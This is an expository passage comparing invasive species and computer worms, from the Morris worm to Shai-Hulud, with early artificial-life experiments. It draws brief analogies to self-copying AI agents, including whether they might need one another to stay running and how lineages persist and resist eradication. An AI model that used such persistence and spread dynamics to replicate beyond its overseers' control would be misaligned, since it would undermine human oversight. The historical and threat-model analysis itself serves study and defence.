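Recent introductions bias the figures the other way, because many species have not yet had time to establish. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants that gardeners had grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 420 (5.3%) had established in the wild. Among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, 253 (31%) had established, which leaves 167 of the other 7,051 (2.4%). Time may not explain the whole gap, since gardeners may have planted the older species more widely or chosen hardier kinds.

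Australia may also have many introduced plants that have yet to become invasive. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of the country's 26,242 alien plant species count as invasive, and that researchers expect another 5,907 to become weeds. If they are right, the invasive share will rise from 10% to 33% without any new introductions. The record therefore supports rough base rates for particular groups and places, but not a general probability that an introduced organism will become established.

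### Counts and costs

Even a low success rate produces many invaders when people move enough species. Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide, with about 200 new ones recorded each year. Studies have documented harm from more than 3,500 of them. The share known to be invasive is 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates. These are probably underestimates.

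Invasive species contributed to 60% of the recorded global extinctions of animals and plants and were the only known cause of 16%. Islands account for 90% of the extinctions in which invaders were a major cause. On Guam, the brown tree snake wiped out the Guam flycatcher and eliminated or greatly reduced many of the island's other birds.

The financial cost is harder to estimate. Roy and colleagues put it at more than $423 billion for 2019, which they consider a gross underestimate. Damage made up 92% of this and spending on control 8%. They report that documented costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. Over fifty years that would be a thousandfold increase, though better record-keeping probably explains much of it.

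Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs*, tried to estimate the costs that records leave out. They took 162 species with reliable cost data and estimated how much each had cost in countries that had the species but had reported no costs. Their models used each country's population, farmland, economic output and area suitable for the species. This raised the cost for 1960 to 2022 from a recorded $127 billion to an estimated $784 billion, with a range from $228 billion to about $5 trillion. The study originally estimated about $2.2 trillion, a figure the Science Media Centre reported, but an *Author Correction* (2025) revised it five months later.

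The corrected total averages about $12 billion a year, far below the IPBES figure, but the two are not directly comparable. The corrected total covers 162 species over six decades, while the IPBES figure covers many more species in a single recent year. A preprint, *Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions*, estimates that 1,419 species cost $10.3 trillion from 1970 to 2020. None of these totals captures the loss of native species well, because such losses are difficult or impossible to price, as *The impacts of biological invasions* explains. The damage is clearly large, but these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

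### What predicts success

The best-supported predictor of establishment is the number of individuals released, which biologists call propagule pressure. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found that larger releases were more likely to establish in every subset of the data. In the 11 experiments with suitable raw data, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. For example, if ten founders had a 20% chance of establishing, a hundred would have about a 74% chance.

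The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100. Populations with close to 10 founders usually failed, while those with close to 100 usually became established. Cassey and colleagues conclude that border controls would have to keep the number of individuals released below 10 to make establishment unlikely, and even then some populations would succeed. Colombia's wild hippopotamuses, which now number well over a hundred, descend from four that the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar kept on his estate.

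This evidence is unusually good for invasion biology because experiments and historical records agree. But the effect was smaller in studies that controlled for other factors, so the number of organisms introduced may partly reflect something else, such as how fast a species breeds. The same problem arises with insects and other organisms released to control pests. Biologists release them in large numbers, and *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that those meant to control weeds establish 61% of the time. But biologists also choose these species carefully, so the size of the releases cannot explain all of their success.

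A matching climate also helps a species invade. Blaise Petitpierre and colleagues (2012) compared the native and invaded ranges of 50 plant species and found that fewer than 15% had more than a tenth of their invaded range in climates unlike those in their native range. But a matching climate doesn't make an invasion likely, because most species that could live somewhere never arrive in sufficient numbers.

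Another explanation, enemy release, is that invaders thrive because they have left their predators and diseases behind. Charles Mitchell and Alison Power (2003) studied 473 European plants that had become established in the United States. On average, 84% fewer species of fungus and 24% fewer species of virus infected them there than in Europe. But plants with fewer infections do not necessarily grow faster, and botanists may have searched less thoroughly for diseases in the United States.

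Introducing an invader's natural enemy is a better test of whether the invader spread because it had escaped its enemies. By the 1920s, prickly pear cactus had overrun about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. In 1926, biologists began releasing an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, and within about a decade the caterpillars had destroyed most of it. Escape from enemies clearly mattered in that case. Other attempts have failed, so it cannot fully explain every invasion.

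Predicting which species will become harmful remains difficult, even with a good model. Schmidt and Drake used plant traits and time since introduction to classify Hawaii's plants with nearly 90% accuracy. Only 39 of the 7,866 species were on the state's list of noxious weeds. A test that correctly classified 90% of harmful species and 90% of harmless ones would catch 35 of the 39 but also flag about 783 harmless species, so fewer than one in twenty flagged plants would be noxious.

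### Delays of decades

Many invaders stay scarce for a long time before they spread. Ingo Kowarik (1995) studied trees and shrubs introduced to Brandenburg, Germany, and found an average delay of 147 years between a species' introduction and its first recorded spread. Soto and colleagues estimate that the costs of damage peak about 46 years after a species arrives.

Some of these delays need no special cause, since even a steadily growing population stays rare for a long time. In other cases, R stays near or below 1 until the surroundings change. Asian fig trees planted in Florida did not spread for decades, because each kind of fig needs its own species of wasp to pollinate it. Hannah Nadel and colleagues described in 1992 how the figs began to seed themselves once the wasps arrived. The loss of a native species can also allow an introduced species to spread. Roy and colleagues report that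 invasive yellow crazy ants reduced the number of native red crabs on Christmas Island, and the population of giant African land snails then exploded.

Harm can also lag behind population growth. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*, a 2026 study of five introduced mammals in Japan, found that raccoons and nutria, a large South American rodent, do more damage as they become more common. Pallas's squirrels, mongooses and masked palm civets do very little damage until they pass a certain density, and then the costs rise steeply. Low damage from these three species is therefore weak evidence that a population is under control.

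### The spongy moth and the Allee effect

Small populations fail partly through bad luck, but some also grow more slowly per member because they are small. Biologists call this slower growth the Allee effect. When the effect is strong, a population below some threshold shrinks and one above it grows.

The clearest field evidence comes from the spongy moth, a European insect whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and other trees. In 1869 some escaped from Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, an amateur entomologist who was breeding them near Boston, and their descendants have spread across much of eastern North America. The females cannot fly and rely on scent to attract males, so many never mate where moths are sparse.

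Suppose each mated female moth leaves two daughters that survive to breed. If 90% of females mate, R is 1.8. If the same kind of moth is spread more thinly and only 40% of females mate, R is 0.8 and the population shrinks. The next generation is even sparser, so a smaller share of females mate, and the colony usually dies out.

Government agencies have set scented traps along the edge of the moth's range for decades, so biologists can see how colonies of different sizes fare. Patrick Tobin and colleagues (2007) found that colonies with low trap counts tended to decline the next year, while larger ones tended to grow. The threshold for growth varied by region, and the moth spread more slowly where it was higher.

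The same mechanism can make an invasion advance in bursts. Derek Johnson and colleagues (2006) found that the edge of the moth's range surged about every four years and stayed still in between. Moths and their eggs regularly reach places beyond the edge, often on vehicles or firewood, but usually in numbers too small to survive. When the populations behind the edge peak, enough moths leave them for new colonies to survive. A pause in the spread is therefore poor evidence that the invasion has ended.

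An Allee effect also makes eradication easier, because a control programme need not kill every individual. Andrew Liebhold and Jordi Bascompte (2003) fitted a model to records of isolated spongy moth colonies and found that killing more than 80% of a small colony would usually be enough, since the survivors would then die out. Since 2000, a US programme called Slow the Spread has used this effect against colonies just beyond the edge of the moth's range, often by spraying artificial scent so that males cannot find females. Its managers estimate that it has cut the rate of spread by more than half.

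Some species have no such threshold. A plant that can fertilise itself does not need a neighbour to breed. AI agents might have a threshold if they needed one another to stay running.

### Cane toads: selection for speed

In 1935, Queensland's sugar industry imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging its crop. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they bred quickly, and their poison killed many of the native predators that tried to eat them. They spread at about 10 kilometres a year for the first few decades, but by the early 2000s they were advancing across northern Australia at about 50 kilometres a year.

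Ben Phillips, Richard Shine and colleagues have argued that the toads evolved to move faster. In 2006 they reported that the first toads to reach a site near Darwin had longer legs than later arrivals, and that longer-legged toads covered more ground. The toads at the front are, almost by definition, those that have travelled furthest. They breed with one another because slower toads have not yet arrived, and the fastest of their offspring form the next front.

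In this process, known as spatial sorting, the genes of fast toads become common at the front because fast toads end up there. Unlike in ordinary natural selection, a fast toad need not leave more offspring than a slow one. Being fast may even be a disadvantage in other ways. Greg Brown and colleagues (2007) found spinal arthritis in about a tenth of large adults in newly invaded areas, and Cameron Hudson and colleagues (2015) found that females at the front bred less often than those in older populations.

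The toads' speed is at least partly inherited. Phillips and colleagues (2010) bred toads from different parts of the range and found that young whose parents came from the front moved faster than those whose parents came from long-settled areas. Landscape may also explain some of the fivefold acceleration in the toads' spread, because northern Australia is flat and warm and may suit them better than the country they crossed earlier.

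### The marbled crayfish: a clone from an aquarium

The marbled crayfish has spread widely with almost no genetic variation. Hobbyists in Germany first noticed it in the mid-1990s. It descends from the slough crayfish of the southeastern United States but has three sets of chromosomes instead of two. Every animal is female, and her unfertilised eggs hatch into copies of her. A single animal released from an aquarium can therefore found a population, with no Allee effect from a shortage of mates.

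Frank Lyko's group (Gutekunst and colleagues 2018) mapped the marbled crayfish's spread in Madagascar, where the area it occupied grew from roughly 1,000 square kilometres in 2007 to more than 100,000 in 2017. The animals there were genetically almost identical to the oldest known stock from the German aquarium trade. The lineage had little inherited variation for selection to act on, and evidently did not need much to spread widely. People contributed by carrying live crayfish to new places to sell as food.

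A clone may be at greater risk in the long run, since a disease that killed one animal could probably kill them all. So far this has not stopped the marbled crayfish from spreading. It also carries crayfish plague, which it usually survives but which kills Europe's native crayfish. The European Union banned keeping and selling it in 2016, two decades after it entered the aquarium trade.

### The chytrid fungus: an invader that kills its hosts

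Chytrid fungus infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and upsets the balance of salts in their blood, which can stop the heart. Simon O'Hanlon and colleagues (2018) used its DNA to trace it to East Asia, and estimated that the strain behind most of the deaths began to spread in the early twentieth century. They suspect that the trade in live amphibians carried it around the world. Invasive species sometimes bring others with them. American bullfrogs introduced the fungus to Europe, according to *Identifying hotspots of invasive alien terrestrial vertebrates in Europe*.

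Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) concluded that the fungus had contributed to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were confirmed or presumed extinct. Another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Max Lambert and colleagues (2020) objected that the evidence for many of these cases was weak and that they could not reproduce the totals. Scheele's team replied that the broad conclusion still held. Biologists identified the fungus only in the late 1990s, after many of the frogs had vanished, so they often have to infer its role from old specimens and the pattern of the decline. Few doubt that it caused extinctions, but the exact number is still uncertain.

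A parasite that kills all its hosts might be expected to die out with them, and Weiss suggested that the contagious dog tumour has lasted partly because it rarely kills. The fungus can wipe out one host species and survive because it infects hundreds of species. Bullfrogs and some other species carry it without becoming very ill, so it can persist in them while it destroys a more vulnerable species nearby.

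### When bred lineages go feral

Weedy rice descends largely from cultivated rice and grows as a weed in rice fields. Farmers bred rice to keep its ripe grains until harvest and to sprout soon after sowing. Weedy rice drops its grains early, and they can lie dormant in the soil for years. These traits make it a poor crop but help it survive in the fields, where it looks enough like the crop to be hard to weed out. Alvaro Durand-Morat and colleagues (2018) estimated that without weedy rice, the United States could produce enough extra rice to feed about 12 million people.

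Attempts to control weedy rice have changed it. In the early 2000s, American farmers began planting rice bred to resist a herbicide, so that they could spray a field and kill only the weeds. Some of the crop then crossed with weedy rice. Marshall Wedger and colleagues (2022) sequenced 48 recent weedy plants from the southern United States and found that most descended from such crosses. Many had inherited the crop's resistance gene, and some others had evolved resistance separately. The hybrids had since become more like their weedy ancestors while keeping the resistance gene.

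Livestock can go feral too. Soto and colleagues rank domestic goats and wild boar, the species that includes domestic pigs, among the five invaders that do the most damage per square kilometre. In Hawaii, introduced pigs spread alien plants through the rainforest, but people also hunt them for food and ceremony, so removing them is contentious.

Most bred lineages do less well on their own. Maize holds its seeds so tightly on the cob that it cannot spread without people, and many breeds of dog would do badly in the wild. Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral reproduction fits these cases well, but whether AI systems are domesticated in a comparable sense is disputed. Weedy rice shows that a bred lineage can lose traits its breeders wanted and keep others that help it resist control.

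### What has stopped invasions

Eradication works best when the invader occupies a small area. In 1984, scientists found about a square metre of the aquarium seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* below the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco. Nobody removed it, and by 2000 it had spread to about 13,000 hectares of the Mediterranean. In June 2000, divers found the same strain in a lagoon near San Diego. Within 17 days, a team was covering it with tarpaulins and pumping chlorine underneath. The work cost more than $7 million, and officials declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006.

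Eradication becomes much less likely to succeed as the infested area grows. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002) examined attempts to eradicate weeds in California. Teams usually succeeded when a weed covered less than one hectare. They eradicated about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn considered eradication beyond 1,000 hectares very unlikely with realistic resources.

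Islands are the main exception. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of eradication attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded, especially against vertebrates. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters spread poisoned bait over South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, and in 2018 the project team declared an area of about 1,000 square kilometres free of rats. Because the sea keeps other rats out, killing the last one completes the eradication unless a ship brings more. Attempts in the open sea have mostly failed because currents keep bringing invaders back. The 88% figure also covers only places where people thought eradication was worth attempting, so it is weak evidence about invaders that have spread across a continent.

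Preventing introductions is usually cheaper than removing established populations, but many countries do little of either. Roy and colleagues found that 83% of countries had no national law specifically on invasive species and that 45% spent nothing on managing them. Rules that weren't made to control invasive species can also help. After an outbreak of bird flu in 2005, the European Union banned imports of caged birds. *Biological invasions*, a global assessment, credits the bans with greatly restricting the bird trade with other continents. The trade in captive-bred birds within Europe continues and could lead to new introductions.

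Once a species is too widespread to eradicate, people can sometimes reduce its numbers with a natural enemy. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus against the country's rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, and the population collapsed. But because rabbits that died within days had little time to pass the virus on, milder strains largely replaced the original within a few years. The surviving rabbits' descendants were also more resistant. Rabbit numbers partly recovered, and in the 1990s Australia turned to a second virus.

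## Computer worms: measured outbreaks from 1988 onward

Australia's rabbits and the myxoma virus both evolved within a few years of the virus's introduction. Computer worms have spread far faster than either, and most changed only when a person rewrote them. Worms also leave traces in network records, so researchers have timed some outbreaks to within seconds.

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other computers. A computer virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Spafford (1991) defined the terms this way in *The Internet Worm Incident*, but many accounts of the 1988 outbreak called the worm a virus.

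### The Xerox PARC worms

The first programs called "worms" did useful work. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 computers shared a network and many stood idle at night. Each worm had several segments, one per machine, which stayed in contact. If one segment stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and sent it a copy of the program. A worm could start on an idle machine only if that machine accepted a request to restart. The programs contained no code for writing to a local disk, so they could not damage anyone's files. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another tested the connections between as many as 120 machines.

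One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. Some of the machines that might still be running the worm were in locked rooms, but the researchers had prepared a message that could shut down every copy. They sent it and the worm stopped, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed.

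The worm's design limited the number of working segments but not the number of attempts to create one. This made no difference as long as new segments started normally. Once they began to crash, the worm was always short of segments and kept trying to replace them.

Worms could also grow when the network split in two. Each half of a two-segment worm would lose contact with the other and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection returned. Shoch and Hupp therefore wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

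The idea of sending one program to hunt another dates back to at least the early 1970s. A program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version sometimes copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, searched for the copies and logged them out. In August 2003, the Welchia worm spread across the open internet, removing another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installing Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Blaster used. But Welchia's search for new machines congested many networks, including one that served the US Navy and Marine Corps.

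### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at MIT. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government sites. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford calls the outbreak the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

Morris did not explain himself publicly at first, and Spafford warned against guessing his motives from the code. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention. The worm contained no instructions to damage files and, unlike the PARC worms, no mechanism for stopping its spread.

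Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each new copy check whether another was already there. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a clean machine appear infected. To get around that defence, Morris made the worm ignore the check one time in seven.

Accounts differ on how this rule worked. According to the Second Circuit, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it found a machine already infected. Spafford, who studied the code, reports that one copy in seven became "immortal" and never looked for others. Either way, extra copies accumulated with repeated attempts to infect a machine, and Morris had badly underestimated how many attempts there would be. Between midnight and 7:30 the next morning, one physics department machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell alone.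 If all of them had succeeded, the machine would have had about 32 immortal copies.

The check was also unreliable for the other six copies in seven. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that if several copies arrived within a few seconds, most of them dropped out of all later checks. When two copies did detect each other, one would quit, but only after spending a long time guessing passwords. On a slow machine, the check often timed out and both copies carried on. The more copies a machine had, the slower it became and the less likely the check was to work.

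Morris had expected people to restart their computers every week or two, which would have cleared out the copies, but the machines overloaded within hours. Princeton's main computer crashed, and at the University of Utah the average number of programs waiting to run on one machine reached 100, when fewer than 10 was normal for that time of night.

The overload also exposed the worm, because administrators noticed their machines slowing down and investigated. Eichin and Rochlis therefore considered the faulty check critical to the worm's eventual failure. A worm that kept to one copy per machine might have lasted much longer. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, cites computer experts who thought a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks while altering files.

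### How the Morris worm ended

Administrators at Berkeley noticed the worm soon after 10 p.m. Eastern time, about five hours after its release. Morris had meanwhile seen how fast it was spreading and phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m., Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. The warning took more than a day to reach many readers, probably because an important mail relay was offline for most of the crisis.

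The Berkeley group sent out its first fixes before 6 a.m. That evening, researchers at Purdue published a simple step that prevented infection. By then, many sites had disconnected from the network or turned off their mail, which delayed the arrival of the fixes. Disconnecting protected a site, but turning off mail did not, because the worm had other ways in. Most machines were back online by 8 November, though monitors recorded the last attempted infection in early December.

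The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines began as a guess. On the evening of 3 November, the day after the release, MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own 2,000 machines had the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, of the MIT team, call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10% to the whole internet, and some wrote that at least 6,000 machines had been hit. GAO found no official count, but cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Spafford's estimate of under 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. Cost estimates are even less certain, and the Harvard researcher's ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

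About 50 people met six days after the release to review the outbreak. They concluded that the worm was stopped quickly almost entirely because Unix experts knew one another and shared what they found. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents. CERT began with a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call, but it could only make recommendations. GAO wanted the government to create a single body for internet security, because nobody managed the internet as a whole.

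The law was also unprepared. A 1986 federal statute covered people who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. GAO noted in 1989 that prosecutors had never used it in a virus case, and that slowing a computer down might not count as preventing its use. A jury nonetheless convicted Morris, who was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove he intended to cause harm. The Second Circuit ruled that intending to gain access was enough, so a worm's author could be guilty even if the damage came from a miscalculation.

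### Code Red and the logistic curve

Only rough estimates exist for the Morris outbreak, but by 2001 researchers could track a worm across the whole internet. Code Red, which attacked web servers running Microsoft software, appeared that July. Every copy of the first version worked through the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly tried computers that earlier ones had already tried. On 19 July a second version appeared in which each copy used a different random list. According to CAIDA (2001), a research group in San Diego that measures internet traffic, this version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. CAIDA found that the two versions were otherwise identical, so this small change in the code had turned a minor worm into a global outbreak.

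A simple model describes a worm that picks its targets at random. Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable computers that have the worm, and let $K$ be the number of others that each infected computer infects per hour at the start, when almost all the vulnerable ones are still clean. As the worm spreads, a growing share of its attempts reach computers that already have it, so

$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,(1-a)$$

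The solution is the logistic curve,

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-K(t-T)}}$$

where $T$ is the time at which half the vulnerable computers have the worm. The number of infections grows almost exponentially at first, increases fastest at time $T$, and then levels off as clean computers run out.

Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver (2002) found that a logistic curve with a $K$ of about 1.8, or a doubling time of about 23 minutes, closely fitted records of Code Red's attempts on 19 July. The presentation *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* puts Code Red's doubling time at about 40 minutes, which would make $K$ about 1. The model predicts that new infections peak at $K/4$ times the number of vulnerable computers per hour. For 359,000 computers, that is about 2,700 a minute with the higher value of $K$ and 1,600 with the lower. CAIDA observed a peak of more than 2,000 a minute,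 which fits a value of $K$ between the two.

In the model, the reproduction number (R) early in an outbreak is $K$ multiplied by the average time a computer stays infected. With a $K$ of 1.8, administrators could have kept R below 1 only by cleaning infected servers within about 33 minutes on average. If cleaning had taken a day, R would have started at about 43, and preventing the outbreak would have required patching about 98% of the servers beforehand. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but hundreds of thousands of servers did not have it.

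Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, Greenwich time, because its author had programmed it to stop copying itself on the 20th of each month and attack the White House website instead. By then it had reached most of the computers it could infect. It began spreading again on 1 August. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, gives an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for the worm and its later strains.

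### Slammer and the limits of the network

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. The number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, according to CAIDA (2003). That is roughly 280 times as fast as Code Red, if Code Red infections doubled every 40 minutes.

Slammer spread faster than Code Red because of how it sent out copies. Code Red contacted an address and waited for a reply, which limited each infected computer to about six attempts a second. Slammer fit in one packet of data and did not wait for a reply. A computer with a one-megabit connection could send 280 copies a second, and one with a 100-megabit connection could send 28,000.

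For about the first 40 seconds, Slammer followed the same kind of growth curve as Code Red. If it had stayed on that curve, it would have infected 90% of 75,000 vulnerable computers in less than three minutes. It took about ten minutes because its copies were competing for bandwidth on the same network links, and they began to run short of it while many vulnerable computers were still uninfected. After three minutes, the copies were making more than 55 million infection attempts a second, and parts of the internet could carry no more traffic.

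Slammer had infected more than 75,000 computers by its tenth minute, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center. That was about a fifth of Code Red's total, even though Slammer spread faster, because fewer computers ran the vulnerable software. The number of vulnerable computers limits how many a worm can infect, and a faster worm just reaches that limit sooner.

Slammer was written only to spread, but the traffic it generated cut off many websites, put thousands of Bank of America cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected within minutes. Network operators contained the outbreak by blocking the type of traffic it used. They could do little to slow its spread in the first few minutes, because keeping R below 1 would have required cleaning each infected computer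 within about 12 seconds.

### WannaCry and Conficker

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It began to spread on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it infected more than 200,000 computers. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that each copy of the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it for about $10, expecting to use it to count infected machines. The worm's author had programmed it to shut down if the address responded, so the registration halted most of the outbreak within hours of its start. Hutchins realised this only afterwards. Nobody has established why the author included the check, though it may have been a crude attempt to prevent researchers from studying the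 worm in a simulated network.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, has lasted much longer. It infected millions of Windows computers, and its authors released five versions in less than five months. A group of companies and researchers then took control of many of the web addresses where infected computers collected new instructions. This kept the authors from making much use of the machines but did not remove the worm.

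Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten (2015) analysed the signals infected computers were still sending to those addresses. Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines still had Conficker, although its makers had apparently abandoned it. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections were declining more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP, the old operating system on many of the infected machines. Conficker shows that a lineage can survive for years after its makers abandon it, even with R below 1, if its copies last long enough.

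### Shai-Hulud and worms in shared code

Programmers build much of their software from packages of code that other people have written. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found keys to the developer's npm account, it used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which other developers might then install.

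The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than 500 packages were affected. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and announced stricter publishing rules. A second version appeared in November, before the rules had fully taken effect, and infected several hundred more packages. It published stolen information in more than 25,000 code repositories and, in some circumstances, tried to delete the user's files.

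Shai-Hulud relied on developers' trust in one another's packages, so it did not need thousands of similar machines with the same unpatched flaw. An average like R describes such a worm poorly because most packages have few users and a handful have millions. The course of an outbreak can depend on whether the worm reaches one popular package early. Its dependence on a central library is also a weakness, because GitHub could delete infected packages for everyone at once, which nobody could do to the copies of Code Red.

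Imitations followed, including one that the security company Socket reported in at least 19 npm packages in February 2026. This worm had a component for rewriting its own code with a language model, but its authors had left that component switched off.

### Why worms barely adapt

Worms multiply quickly and in large numbers, but they lack the useful variation that natural selection needs. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and networks detect and correct most errors. If one copy in a million arrived with an undetected change, Code Red's 359,000 infections would probably have included no altered copy. If one altered copy in a thousand still worked, it would take nearly 2,800 outbreaks of that size, on average, to produce a single working variant, which might spread no better than the original.

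Worms also lack the smooth fitness landscape of Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases of evolution, because most random changes to a program break it. The corrupted PARC worm, which did a lot of damage but could not start a healthy segment, is an example if Shoch and Hupp were right about the cause.

In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008), Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami and Péter Ször argued that malware could in principle be made to evolve new behaviour, and worried about what would happen if someone managed it. Some malicious programs already rewrote themselves with each copy to avoid detection, but this changed only their appearance and left their behaviour the same. Selection can favour a disguise that antivirus software misses, but it cannot build new abilities from variation in appearance alone.

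Viruses that infected Microsoft Word documents in the 1990s came closest to natural mutation in the wild. Vesselin Bontchev (1997) described how faults in Word sometimes corrupted these viruses as they copied themselves, and how some damaged versions could still spread. One reason was that virus writers had often programmed them to skip any instruction that caused an error, so a damaged line did not stop the rest of the program from running. Two viruses in the same document could even exchange parts. These accidents produced many new variants, but they were mostly slight alterations or losses, with no sign of a steady build-up of new abilities.

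Selection later favoured some variants of WannaCry over others. In 2019, researchers at the security company Sophos reported more than 12,000 variants. Nearly all the infections they examined came from versions that no longer shut down when Hutchins's web address responded and could no longer encrypt files. People had probably made the first change by editing the code. The second made the worm harmless, so victims had no reason to notice or remove it. Because WannaCry skipped computers that already had a copy, the broken versions also protected machines from the working one, much as some mutant clones in the oesophagus suppress tumours.

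Human authors, however, supply most of the variation. A person made Code Red choose its targets at random, and people wrote each new version of Conficker and Shai-Hulud. An author can change many parts of a program together and test the result before releasing it, which can produce improvements that random mutation would almost never find. But writing a new version takes days or months, while an outbreak like Slammer is largely over in minutes, and a worm abandoned by its authors, like Conficker, stops changing.

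### Uniform software

A worm can infect only computers that share the weakness it uses, so uniform software allows larger outbreaks. The Morris worm worked on two types of computer running versions of Berkeley Unix, so most of the internet was never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that "Diversity is good" and compared it to genetic diversity in living things. Spafford thought promoting incompatible systems in response would be a mistake, because they would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people with the knowledge to help when something went wrong.

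The logistic model gives some support to both views. If the servers Code Red attacked had been divided equally among four unrelated kinds of software, each copy would have had a quarter as many targets and initially infected 0.45 computers an hour instead of 1.8. The worm would have doubled every 92 minutes instead of every 23, and it could have infected only about 90,000 computers. But if each computer stayed infected for a day, R would still have started at about 11. Bringing R below 1 through diversity alone would have taken 44 equally common kinds of software. An author can also write a worm that attacks several kinds, as Morris did with two.

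In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, who had helped deal with the Morris worm at MIT, and six colleagues warned that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. Worms could also spread through rare software. In 2004, the Witty worm attacked security products running on only about 12,000 vulnerable computers. Colleen Shannon and David Moore (2004) found that it infected most of them within 45 minutes, helped by starting from about 110 computers at once. Witty also overwrote data on the disks of infected computers until the computers crashed. Each one usually sent out many copies of the worm before it crashed, so the crashes did not protect other computers.

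Uniformity can help defenders too, since one fix works on every copy of the same software. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, which blocked many of the unsolicited connections that worms like Blaster had used. Millions of computers gained this protection without their owners needing to know about worms.

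## Experiments with evolving self-copying programs

Worms barely adapt, because computers copy them almost perfectly and most random changes would break them. Since about 1990, researchers have built artificial worlds that remove one or both of these obstacles. Simple programs in these worlds copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processor time.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra, to run on an imaginary computer simulated inside a real one. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that programs that evolved in real machine code might escape, and would be hard to eradicate since their code would keep changing. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, because it is so fragile.

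Ray therefore designed a language that could tolerate mutation. It had only 32 instructions, and none of them contained a number. In most machine code, an instruction to jump elsewhere in the program gives an exact address, so one wrong digit sends the program to the wrong place. A Tierran program instead gave a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the computer searched nearby memory for the complementary pattern. A jump marked 0001, for example, led to the nearest 1110.

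The memory held 60,000 instructions. Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any program could read or run the code inside. Programs took turns on the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. The system flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally flipped other bits at random.

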